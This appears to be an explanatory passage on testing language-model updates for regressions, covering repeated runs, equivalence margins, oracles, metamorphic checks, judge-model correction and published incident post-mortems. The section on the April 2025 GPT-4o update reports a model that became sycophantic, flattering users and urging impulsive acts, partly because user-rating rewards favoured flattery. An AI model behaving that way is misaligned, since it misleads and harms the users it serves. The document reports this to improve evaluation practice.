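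For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the ten-run results with a single run of each model at temperature zero. The single runs missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions they marked as changed, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. Those 83 were about 5% of all unchanged questions, not 25% as the abstract says. Some of the disagreement between the single-run and ten-run results may come from the different temperatures.

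Missed changes are more worrying for the supplier company. Suppose the old model always answers "hold" to Brandt's email and the new one does so 88% of the time, as in the earlier made-up example. A single test will probably pass. The new model would answer "hold" in all of ten runs 28% of the time, and in all of thirty runs only 2%.

Repeats multiply the cost of testing, so Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping cases that never vary. On one large benchmark, the original model gave the same result in all ten runs on nearly half the questions, and the other questions contained most of the flips that compression caused. This approach works for small disturbances such as rounding, but it is risky for new weights, which can turn an answer from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, as the Qwen update did. An email that the old model always held correctly may therefore still need to be in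 the test set.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

Suppose a smaller company tests 200 emails and finds 12 losses and 10 gains. McNemar's statistic is 0.18 and the p-value is about 0.67. A test on 200 emails could easily miss a difference that matters, so this result doesn't show that the update made no difference. Singh summarises the general point as "detection is not certification". In an audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, none came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

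To show that an update is good enough, a company first chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it is willing to accept. It then calculates a confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and the new model passes only if the whole interval lies above that loss. For the 200 emails:

change = (10 − 12) / 200 = −1.0 percentage point

standard error = √((22/200 − 0.01²) / 200) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

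95% interval = −1.0 ± 1.96 × 2.3, or about −5.6 to +3.6 percentage points

If the margin is 3 points, the new model fails, because a loss of 3 points is well inside the interval. The company still doesn't know whether the model is worse, and it needs to test more emails to find out. The table applies the same margin to two other comparisons.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy, with 95% interval | Significant difference? | Loss of 3 points excluded? |
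|---|---|---|---|
| 200 emails, 12 losses and 10 gains | −1.0 (−5.6 to +3.6) | No | No |
| 1,000 emails, 60 losses and 80 gains | +2.0 (−0.3 to +4.3) | No | Yes |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama with 8-bit working values | −0.29 (−0.57 to −0.01) | Yes | Yes |

The change in the last row is statistically significant but still acceptable under this margin. Whether that is reassuring depends on who chose the margin and why. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a difference of 10 points between the languages. Four models' scores differed significantly, by up to 4.8 points, yet the paper describes their results as practically equivalent. A company paying suppliers would probably not consider nearly five extra wrong records in every hundred practically equivalent.

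The number of cases required depends on churn and the margin. With a 5% risk of passing a model that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally accurate, Singh's formula comes to roughly:

cases needed = 6.2 × churn / margin²

With 11% churn and a 3-point margin, the smaller company needs about 760 emails. If the new model is one point worse, the test has to distinguish a 1-point loss from a 3-point loss, which takes about 1,700 emails. With 14% churn and a 2-point margin, the test needs 2,164 emails even when the models are equal, and halving the margin quadruples that number. The formula doesn't include how difficult the cases are. Among the compressed models that Singh studied, a hard science test needed far fewer questions than an easier general one, because fewer of its answers changed.

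Singh uses this formula to rule out both a gain and a loss beyond the margin, and gives 1,855 questions as a typical requirement for a 2-point margin. That is too few to rule out both, because two equally accurate models would pass both tests only about 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 2,570 questions. A company that only wants to rule out a loss beyond the margin can use 1,855.

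### Rare failures and false alarms

A margin for average accuracy doesn't protect suppliers from the failure that R1 forbids. If one email in a hundred announces new bank details and the new model makes the payment every time, accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The company needs a separate test made up of such emails, and it will hope to see no failures.

If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives an upper limit on the failure rates reasonably compatible with a clean result. This limit is about 3/*n*, or almost exactly 1% for 300 trials. For the 2,000 clean runs in R1, it would be about 0.15%. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

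A 1% limit on the failure rate may not be low enough. If 20 emails a day should be held, a 1% failure rate would send about one wrong payment a working week. Passing 100 trials without a failure gives even less assurance, because a model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing them all.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the emails that will arrive. Running Brandt's email 300 times can bound the failure rate only for that email. To bound the rate for all suppliers who change banks, the company needs 300 different emails, or at least many different ones with a few runs each.

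Running many separate tests creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose the company checks its four contract clauses in each of five languages and uses the 5% significance level for each of the 20 checks. If the update changed nothing and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that has to investigate false alarms this often will soon start ignoring alarms.

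The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks, so each of 20 checks has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%, but it also misses more real regressions. Another option is to repeat any failed check on fresh emails, where a false alarm will recur only about one time in twenty.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the groups. The first pools all the losses and gains into a single test, which works best if the update did similar damage everywhere. The second takes the group with the strongest sign of decline and simulates coin tosses for every group to see how often the worst group would look that bad by chance. This works better if the update broke only the German emails. The third, Fisher's method, is a compromise that combines the groups' p-values into one.

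### Average success and consistency

The company can measure an average precisely and still not know whether the same email will get the same treatment every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The tasks came in groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every task six times.

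From the six attempts, the researchers calculated the chance that four chosen at random would all be right. If *c* of the six are right, this is:

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

If a model gets five of six tries right, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four tries picked at random from those six are all right is only one in three. The score for a group of four variants is the product of their four chances, which amounts to requiring 16 correct answers.

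The best five models got 96% to 98% of tasks right on a single try. They got 94% to 98% right on all four tries at the same wording, so repeating a task lowered their scores little, if at all. When all four variants had to be right on all four tries, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 81% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt and half from tasks it sometimes got right.

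The 86% is not a failure rate for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had already failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for plain-text emails. Requiring 16 right answers also magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

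Settings can change consistency without changing what a model can do. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to its maximum, the share of groups in which all 16 answers were right rose from 35% to 68%. At both settings, the model almost always got at least one of the 16 right, so a test that allows retries would probably miss the effect of a lower default effort.

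Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose one model always misreads the same 20 of 1,000 emails, while another has a 2% chance of misreading any email. Both are 98% accurate. Over 16 runs, the first model reads 98% of the emails correctly every time, but the second does so for only 72%. A company using the first model can find the 20 emails and add a rule for them. The second model's errors have no pattern, but the company can run each email three times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this cuts the error rate from 2% to about 0.12%, at three times the cost. An update that replaced one kind of model with the other would leave accuracy at 98% but make the existing safeguard useless.

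## Deciding whether a changed answer is still acceptable

The company can count 60 losses and 80 gains only if it already knows which records are right. In testing, the rule, program, model or person that decides this is called the oracle. The amount in Brandt's email has a simple oracle, because the company owes her 4,500 euros and any other figure is wrong. But suppose the model also writes a one-sentence summary of each email for the purchasing department. The old model wrote "Brandt asks us to hold 4,500 euros until new bank details arrive." The new one writes "Don't pay the 4,500 euros before the supplier sends its updated account number." Both summaries are right, although the only words they share are "4,500" and "euros".

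The difficulty of deciding whether an output is right is called the oracle problem. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that language models make it worse because their output is open-ended, varies from run to run, depends heavily on context, and can be valid in several different forms. Companies also have fewer labelled examples than they used to. To train an older kind of program to read invoices, the company would have needed thousands of emails paired with correct records, and it could have set some aside for testing. A language model needs only a prompt, so the company may have no labelled emails.

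### "Same as before" and "correct"

One approach is to store the old model's answers and check that the new model gives the same ones. Programmers often do this with old software that nobody fully understands. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) define a regression test for generative AI applications as a check that the answer stays the same after a change of model. They also ask whether traditional testing tools suit models whose answers vary.

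Comparing a new model's answers with the old model's stored answers can mislead even when each field has only one right value. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, the old model got 800 right and the new one 820. Both got 120 wrong, and suppose they made the same mistake on 100 of those. The new model then matches the stored answers on 840 emails, 740 of them right and 100 wrong. It fails the comparison on the other 160, but 80 of those are improvements. A perfect model would match on only 800 emails and so score lower than the new model.

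Matching the old answers is a sensible test when an update is supposed to leave them unchanged, as with faster serving software. It can also be a first step towards a better test, because stored answers become a record of what is right once a clerk has corrected them.

### Seven oracles for one email

The table orders the oracles by how much room they leave for interpretation, from least to most. Human reviewers come last, but the company relies on them to write the correct records and to check the model judge.

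| Oracle | Example for Brandt's email | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The amount equals the 4500.00 that a clerk recorded. | One correct record per email | Mistakes in the clerk's record; it also fails right answers in other words |
| Running code or reconciling totals | A program subtracts the credit on file from the invoice total and compares the result. | A program and reliable data to compare with | Errors outside the sum, such as a wrong "pay" |
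| Property check | The amount appears in the email, and the due date is later than the email. | A few lines of code | 4,850 euros, which also appears in the email |
| Paired inputs | Someone rephrases the email, and the amount must not change. | Two model calls per test, and a check on the rephrasing | A mistake the model makes both times |
| Comparison with a reference | A program scores the summary by its similarity to a clerk's summary. | One reference summary per email | A single wrong digit |
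| Model judge | Another model receives the email and the summary and returns "pass" or "fail". | One model call per answer, plus human labels to check the judge | Errors that look plausible |
| Human reviewer | A clerk compares the summary with the email. | A few minutes per answer | Slips, and points on which reviewers disagree |

The company should use the highest row that fits each field. All five fields of the payment record suit the first three rows, once a clerk has written down the right values. The summary doesn't, and comparing it with a reference can be misleading. ROUGE, one of the measures that Ueno and colleagues list, scores how much of a reference text an output reproduces. If the old summary is the reference, a copy with 4,850 instead of 4,500 reproduces eleven of its twelve words, while the new model's correct summary reproduces two. Measures that compare meaning work better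 for reworded text, but one wrong digit may still barely change their scores.

### Checks on pairs of inputs

Checks on paired inputs are attractive because they can be run without knowing the correct answers. Software engineers have used them since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language models with a method called CheckList, which introduced the three types of behavioural test now in common use.

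A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer, such as a one-line email that asks for 300 euros. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the sender's first name, and requires the same record as before. A directional expectation test changes something that should matter in a known way. For example, adding a notice of new bank details to an ordinary invoice must change "pay" to "hold", and adding a further credit of 100 euros must lower the amount by 100. CheckList arranges these tests in a grid with a column for each of the three types and a row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, so that testers can see which combinations they haven't tried.

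Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to Microsoft, Google and Amazon's commercial programs for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Changing a place name in a tweet about an airline changed the verdict in 7.0% of cases for Microsoft, 20.8% for Google and 14.8% for Amazon. On sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", all three programs failed at least 98% of the time. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) later adapted the same kinds of change to large language models.

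*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) is the largest study of paired inputs on large language models. The researchers collected 191 such rules from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. When the researchers examined 937 of these failures by hand, only about 60% were real errors. The rest were false alarms, for example because the rephrasing had changed the meaning or because the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%. A company should therefore check a sample of failures for each rule before relying on that rule.

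False alarms matter less when comparing two versions. A bad rephrasing is likely to cause a false alarm with both models, so the company learns more from a rise in the failure rate than from the rate itself. Terragni recommends running such tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and checking for that rise.

But a model can be consistently wrong. If the new model turns "4.500,00" into 4.5 no matter how the supplier words the email, it will pass every rephrasing test, and may even score higher than an old model that was usually right. The directional test would catch this, because a further credit of 100 euros would lower the recorded amount by only 0.1.

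### Testing groups of cases

Even when a company has a correct answer for every case, it still has to decide how many changed answers amount to a failed test. The toxicity study by Ma and colleagues was an early attempt to settle this for hosted language models. It used 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub as well as the 1,000 internet comments, with human labels as the correct answers. The researchers tried four prompts on five OpenAI models and treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update.

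Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 resulting comparisons, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of the regressions, the model was completely consistent across 20 repeated runs, so chance variation is unlikely to explain most of them. Even among the comparisons where accuracy rose, 87.9% had at least one answer that went from right to wrong. A traditional test suite, which fails if any answer breaks, would therefore have rejected almost every update, including most of those that improved accuracy.

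Ma and colleagues propose testing slices instead, which are groups of similar cases. A slice's test fails only if accuracy within the group drops by more than a set amount. In their study, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub set but accounted for 90% of the regressions. On the same task, one update lowered accuracy on GitHub by an average of 16.8 percentage points and raised it on the internet comments by 11.8. For the supplier company, invoices with German number formats could be one slice and emails about new bank details another, with no failures allowed in the second.

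The researchers could sort the GitHub discussions because an earlier study had labelled them by topic and severity. Most companies have no such labels. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for groups without them. It shows two models' outputs side by side, uses GPT-4 to describe how they differ, and uses GPT-3.5 to mark the outputs that show each difference. The user then revises the prompt until the new model behaves comparably to the old one.

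Twelve experienced prompt writers tried the tool. In 15 minutes per set of outputs, they found 165 errors with it and 86 with a spreadsheet. With the tool, they found only slightly more kinds of error, an average of 2.56 against 2.22. In a second task, they had 15 minutes to adapt a prompt from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3. Those with the tool made an average of 4.55 edits and reached a BERTScore of 0.704, while those without it made 2.6 edits and reached 0.625. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so a higher score doesn't establish that the summaries had fewer factual errors.

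The weak point was the marking. In a test with known differences, 69% of the outputs that GPT-3.5 marked as having a difference did have it, but GPT-3.5 marked only 38% of the outputs that had it. Someone who relied on the marks would have thought most problems were much rarer than they were. Newer models are surely better at this, but much of the later work still deals with how to use a model as an oracle when it makes mistakes.

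### A pass rate that hides a decline

Suppose the company has a judge check 1,000 summaries from each model. The judge passes 95% of the correct summaries, whichever model wrote them. It catches 80% of the old model's incorrect ones but only 35% of the new model's, which read more fluently.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right summaries | 960 | 900 |
| Right summaries that the judge passes | 912 | 855 |
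| Wrong summaries | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong summaries that the judge passes | 8 | 65 |
| Total passed | 920 | 920 |

The judge passes 92% of summaries from both models, although the share of right summaries has fallen from 96% to 90%. A clerk who checks the judge's work by reading only the rejected summaries is unlikely to notice the drop, because the judge rejects 80 from each model, of which 32 are wrong for the old model and 35 for the new one. Most of the new model's extra errors are in the summaries that passed. If she reads 100 of those from each model, she can expect to find about one error from the old model and seven from the new one.

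The company can correct the pass rate if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Write *θ* for the true share of right answers, *q₁* for the share of right answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity) and *q₀* for the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). The pass rate *p* then has two parts, right answers that pass and wrong answers that pass:

*p* = *θq₁* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q₀*)

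Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (*p* + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. The formula gives (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 96% for the old model and (0.92 + 0.35 − 1) / 0.30 = 90% for the new one.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected pass rate is too high when true accuracy is below (1 − *q₀*) / (2 − *q₀* − *q₁*) and too low when it is above. This threshold is 80% when the judge grades the old model, so the uncorrected rate understates that model's true accuracy of 96%. The threshold is about 93% for the new model, so the uncorrected rate overstates its true accuracy of 90%. Both errors move the pass rate towards 92%.

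### Why each version needs its own labels

Measuring *q₀* and *q₁* requires people to label some of the answers and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The rates should be measured again for each new model. In the example, applying the old model's rates to the new model's pass rate would give 96% again and hide the whole decline.

Reusing the rates can also reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of rates widened that false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval far from the true difference. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction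 formula magnified the mismatch because it divides by *q₀* + *q₁* − 1, which is small when the judge is poor.

Separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler got better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = share right among labelled answers + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on all answers − its pass rate on labelled answers)

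The weight *λ* shrinks when the judge is poor. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, although by about 15 points, which is too many.

A weak judge may save the company very little labelling. Suppose a clerk labels 200 of the new model's summaries, chosen at random, and the judge grades 1,000 others. The clerk's labels alone would estimate the share of correct summaries to within about 4.2 percentage points. Using those labels to correct the judge's pass rate would increase the margin of error to about 13 points, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Combining the clerk's labels with the judge's grades using PPI++ would yield a margin of about 4.0 points. Lee and colleagues recognise that human labels alone are sometimes more precise, depending on the judge's error rates and the model's true accuracy. A judge that catches 35% of errors can still find some that people would otherwise miss,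 but the company shouldn't use it to measure accuracy.

### How reliable current judges are

Some judges do much better than the one in the example. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 87.1% of the similar ones and 96.8% of the others. The study then applied the correction formula to 65,704 pairs and stated that this assumes the judge's error rates are the same throughout.

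Two strong judge models can also agree closely. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded about 20,500 model responses to requests that might breach research ethics, and they reached the same decision on 96.3% of the responses. Agreement fell to 92.4% when the request disguised its purpose. In an audit of 1,000 responses, people also agreed least on disguised requests, both with one another and with the judges. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since two models may make the same mistake.

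Judges do worse when they have to choose the better of two answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges from two families on four data sets. Swapping the order of the answers changed 14.7% of the verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges. A company that compares old and new summaries this way should therefore run each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

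Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In the same study, the smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five. Independent voters who were right less than half the time would have done worse with more votes. The stronger MiniMax judges also made highly correlated errors (a correlation of about 0.7), so they gained far less from extra votes than independent voters would have.

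People set the standard for judges, but people don't always agree with one another. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On one set of comparisons, kappa was 0.920 between people and 0.753 between the best judge and people. On a set of technical answers, the figures were 0.562 and 0.620. When people disagree as much as they did on the technical answers, the company may need to define a good summary more precisely before testing. For instance, two clerks might disagree about whether a summary of Brandt's email must mention the damaged pallet.

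### When the judge itself changes

Updates can also change the model used to judge answers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study included five changes from an older model to a newer one, and each made the grading harsher or more lenient. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen scores fall sharply even if the quality of its students' writing had stayed the same.

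A change in a judge's average severity is fairly easy to correct, but an update can also damage its ability to tell good work from bad. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score 300 research proposals. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and every response parsed. The same update did not cause this problem when the model judged computer code.

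The three updates each replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, which was 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same judge did.

One remedy is to keep using the same version of the judge. A company can do this indefinitely with an open-weight judge, but a hosted one lasts only until the provider withdraws it. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. A frozen judge also keeps the standard consistent without making it accurate, and it may be poor at catching the errors of newer models, as in the example above.

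If the judge has to change, the company can re-score the old model's stored outputs with the new judge. Suppose the old judge passed 92% of the old model's summaries, while the new judge passes 86% of those same summaries and 88% of the new model's. The new model is two points ahead on the same judge, and the apparent four-point fall from 92% to 88% comes from the change of judge. This comparison is possible only if the company kept the old outputs, and the new judge may not grade them as well as the old one did. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges retrained on stronger models' answers did slightly worse at grading weaker models' answers with some training methods and better with another.

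The most informative remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with human labels that every new judge grades. Because the answers and labels never change, the judge must have changed if the scores move by more than chance would explain. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this to separate changes in a judge from changes in the product it monitors. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. It did the same in 110 of 120 runs when Li gave the judge a stricter prompt. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, a common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

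Anchor sets needn't be large. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five changes, though detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift, took about 100. Adjusting the new scores to match 100 human-graded essays removed, on average, almost all of the false 133-point decline, but it didn't make the judges accurate on individual essays. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge still put 26% of the essays on the wrong side after adjustment.

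Zhang and Yang use about 200 calls on an anchor set to decide what to do with a new judge. If the new judge gives most answers the same score, the company shouldn't use it. If the order of the answers has changed by more than a rerun would explain, the company should re-score everything or keep the old judge, because adjusting the scores can't restore the old order. If the scores have only moved up or down together, the company can adjust them.

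A small set of anchors can still understate the change. GPT-5.5 graded more harshly than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors, but by 0.73 on a larger pool. The two versions placed 33% of the proposals in that pool on opposite sides of the cut-off, and adjustment reduced this only to 19%.

An anchor set made only of the old model's answers can show that the judge hasn't changed, but not whether the judge misses the new model's errors. Before the supplier company trusts the judge's pass rate, it therefore needs to add labelled summaries from each new model, including some that the judge passed.

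## What test suites miss

An oracle can only check the cases that somebody runs. If none of the company's test emails announces new bank details, a model that always pays suppliers who announce them can pass every test. OpenAI and Anthropic test far more than the company could, yet both have released changes that made their products worse and then published accounts of what their tests had missed.

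### Coverage without lines of code

Coverage is how much of a system its tests exercise. Programmers usually measure it in lines of code. If the tests run 900 of a program's 1,000 lines, coverage is 90%, and a tool can list the 100 lines that were not run.

Measuring how many lines of code the tests run is of little use for the supplier emails. The company's own code builds a request, sends it and acts on the reply, so two test emails, one with an invoice that should be paid and one with an invoice that should be held, may run nearly every line. The model's software has no separate lines for German invoices or new bank details, so every email runs through the same code and only the numbers being processed differ.

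Even in ordinary programs, tests can run every line without showing that the program does everything it should. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, or return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A faulty version leaves out the −1 rule. Two tests with ordinary numbers run every line and pass. A third test exposes the fault but doesn't increase line coverage, because the missing rule has no line to run.

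One proposed alternative to line coverage is to count how many of the requirements in a prompt the tests cover. A requirement counts as covered if directing a language model's attention to it makes at least one test more predictable to the model. On two sets of programming problems, tests generated using this measure revealed 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by line coverage. The experiment tested programs written by models, but counting requirements also suits tests of a model's own answers.

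Coverage for a workflow built on a model can be defined as the share of combinations of required behaviour, kind of input and operating condition that have enough test cases to reveal a failure. The company's contract has four clauses, so with five languages and three conditions (a new email, a reply in a long thread and an email with an attachment), there are 60 combinations. If the company has adequate tests for 45 of them, its coverage is 75%.

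The company could also weight the combinations by how often they occur. If the 15 untested ones make up 1% of emails, coverage rises to 99%, even if that 1% includes every email from a Polish supplier changing banks. Neither figure accounts for combinations that nobody has thought of, because there is no complete list of the ways suppliers write emails, as there is of the lines in a program.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

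On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

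The update did well in offline evaluations, which run stored prompts without live users, and in A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

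The A/B tests were badly suited to catching the increase in flattery because they partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, the training makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then raises its test score.

OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B tests liked it, and later said this was the wrong call. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one.

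### Claude's serving bugs, August–September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the company's serving layer. In one, which began on 5 August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

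The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the answer, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word. The third came from new code for choosing tokens, which sometimes discarded the most likely one. Anthropic had removed an old workaround that hid the underlying bug, believing the cause was fixed. This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change it. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

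Anthropic says its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial trials on small groups missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming agent may make a syntax error, see the error message and correct it. The finished program passes the test, although the user has waited longer for it.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. It then committed to running more sensitive evaluations continuously on its live systems, and it added tests for unexpected characters.

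An average can hide a fault like the routing error. Suppose a misrouted request succeeds 70% of the time instead of 90%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall success falls by 0.16 percentage points. By the detection formula, a test with 1,000 cases and 14% churn has about a 7% chance of detecting that drop. With 16% misrouted, success falls by 3.2 points and the chance rises to about 86%. This assumes test requests go through the same routing as users' requests. Tests sent straight to a healthy server can't find the fault.

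### Claude Code, March–April 2026

The next set of faults was in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes. None of the changes affected companies that called the models directly through the API.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

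With the second change, on 26 March, Anthropic meant to clear the older part of Claude's reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code should have done this once, but because of a bug it did so again at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

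This bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the version that customers used. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

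On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not give a margin of error or say how many evaluations it ran, so chance may account for part of the 3%, but a similar drop in two models makes a real effect more likely.

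Anthropic has since committed to running a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers receive.

### Comparing the causes

The times in the table run from the start of each fault to the first full fix or reversal, except in the fifth row, which gives the longest time for any affected model.

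| Change | Why testing didn't prevent it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI gave user ratings more weight than testers' unease. | 5 days |
| Claude Code length limit | The first set of evaluations was too narrow. | 4 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests | The fault affected few requests at first, and the evaluations were noisy. | 30 days |
| Unexpected characters | The evaluations missed it, perhaps because Claude recovered from isolated mistakes. | 8 days |
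| Discarded tokens | The fault depended on batch size and configuration. | Up to 18 days |
| Lost reasoning | The fault occurred only in resumed sessions, and other changes hid it. | 15 days |
| Lower default effort | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted. | 34 days |

Running more cases of the same kind would mainly help with noise, and even that can be impractical. It would take about 340,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.16-point drop in the routing example. More maths questions would not measure flattery, nor would more new conversations reproduce a session that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic already had the test result for the lower default effort, but had misjudged how much accuracy its users would give up for speed.

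### Choosing the cases

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, taken from bug reports and support requests and ranked by their effect on users. This is enough to reveal large changes, but it can't rule out uncommon failures. If a model handles 50 different emails without an error, its failure rate could still be about 6%.

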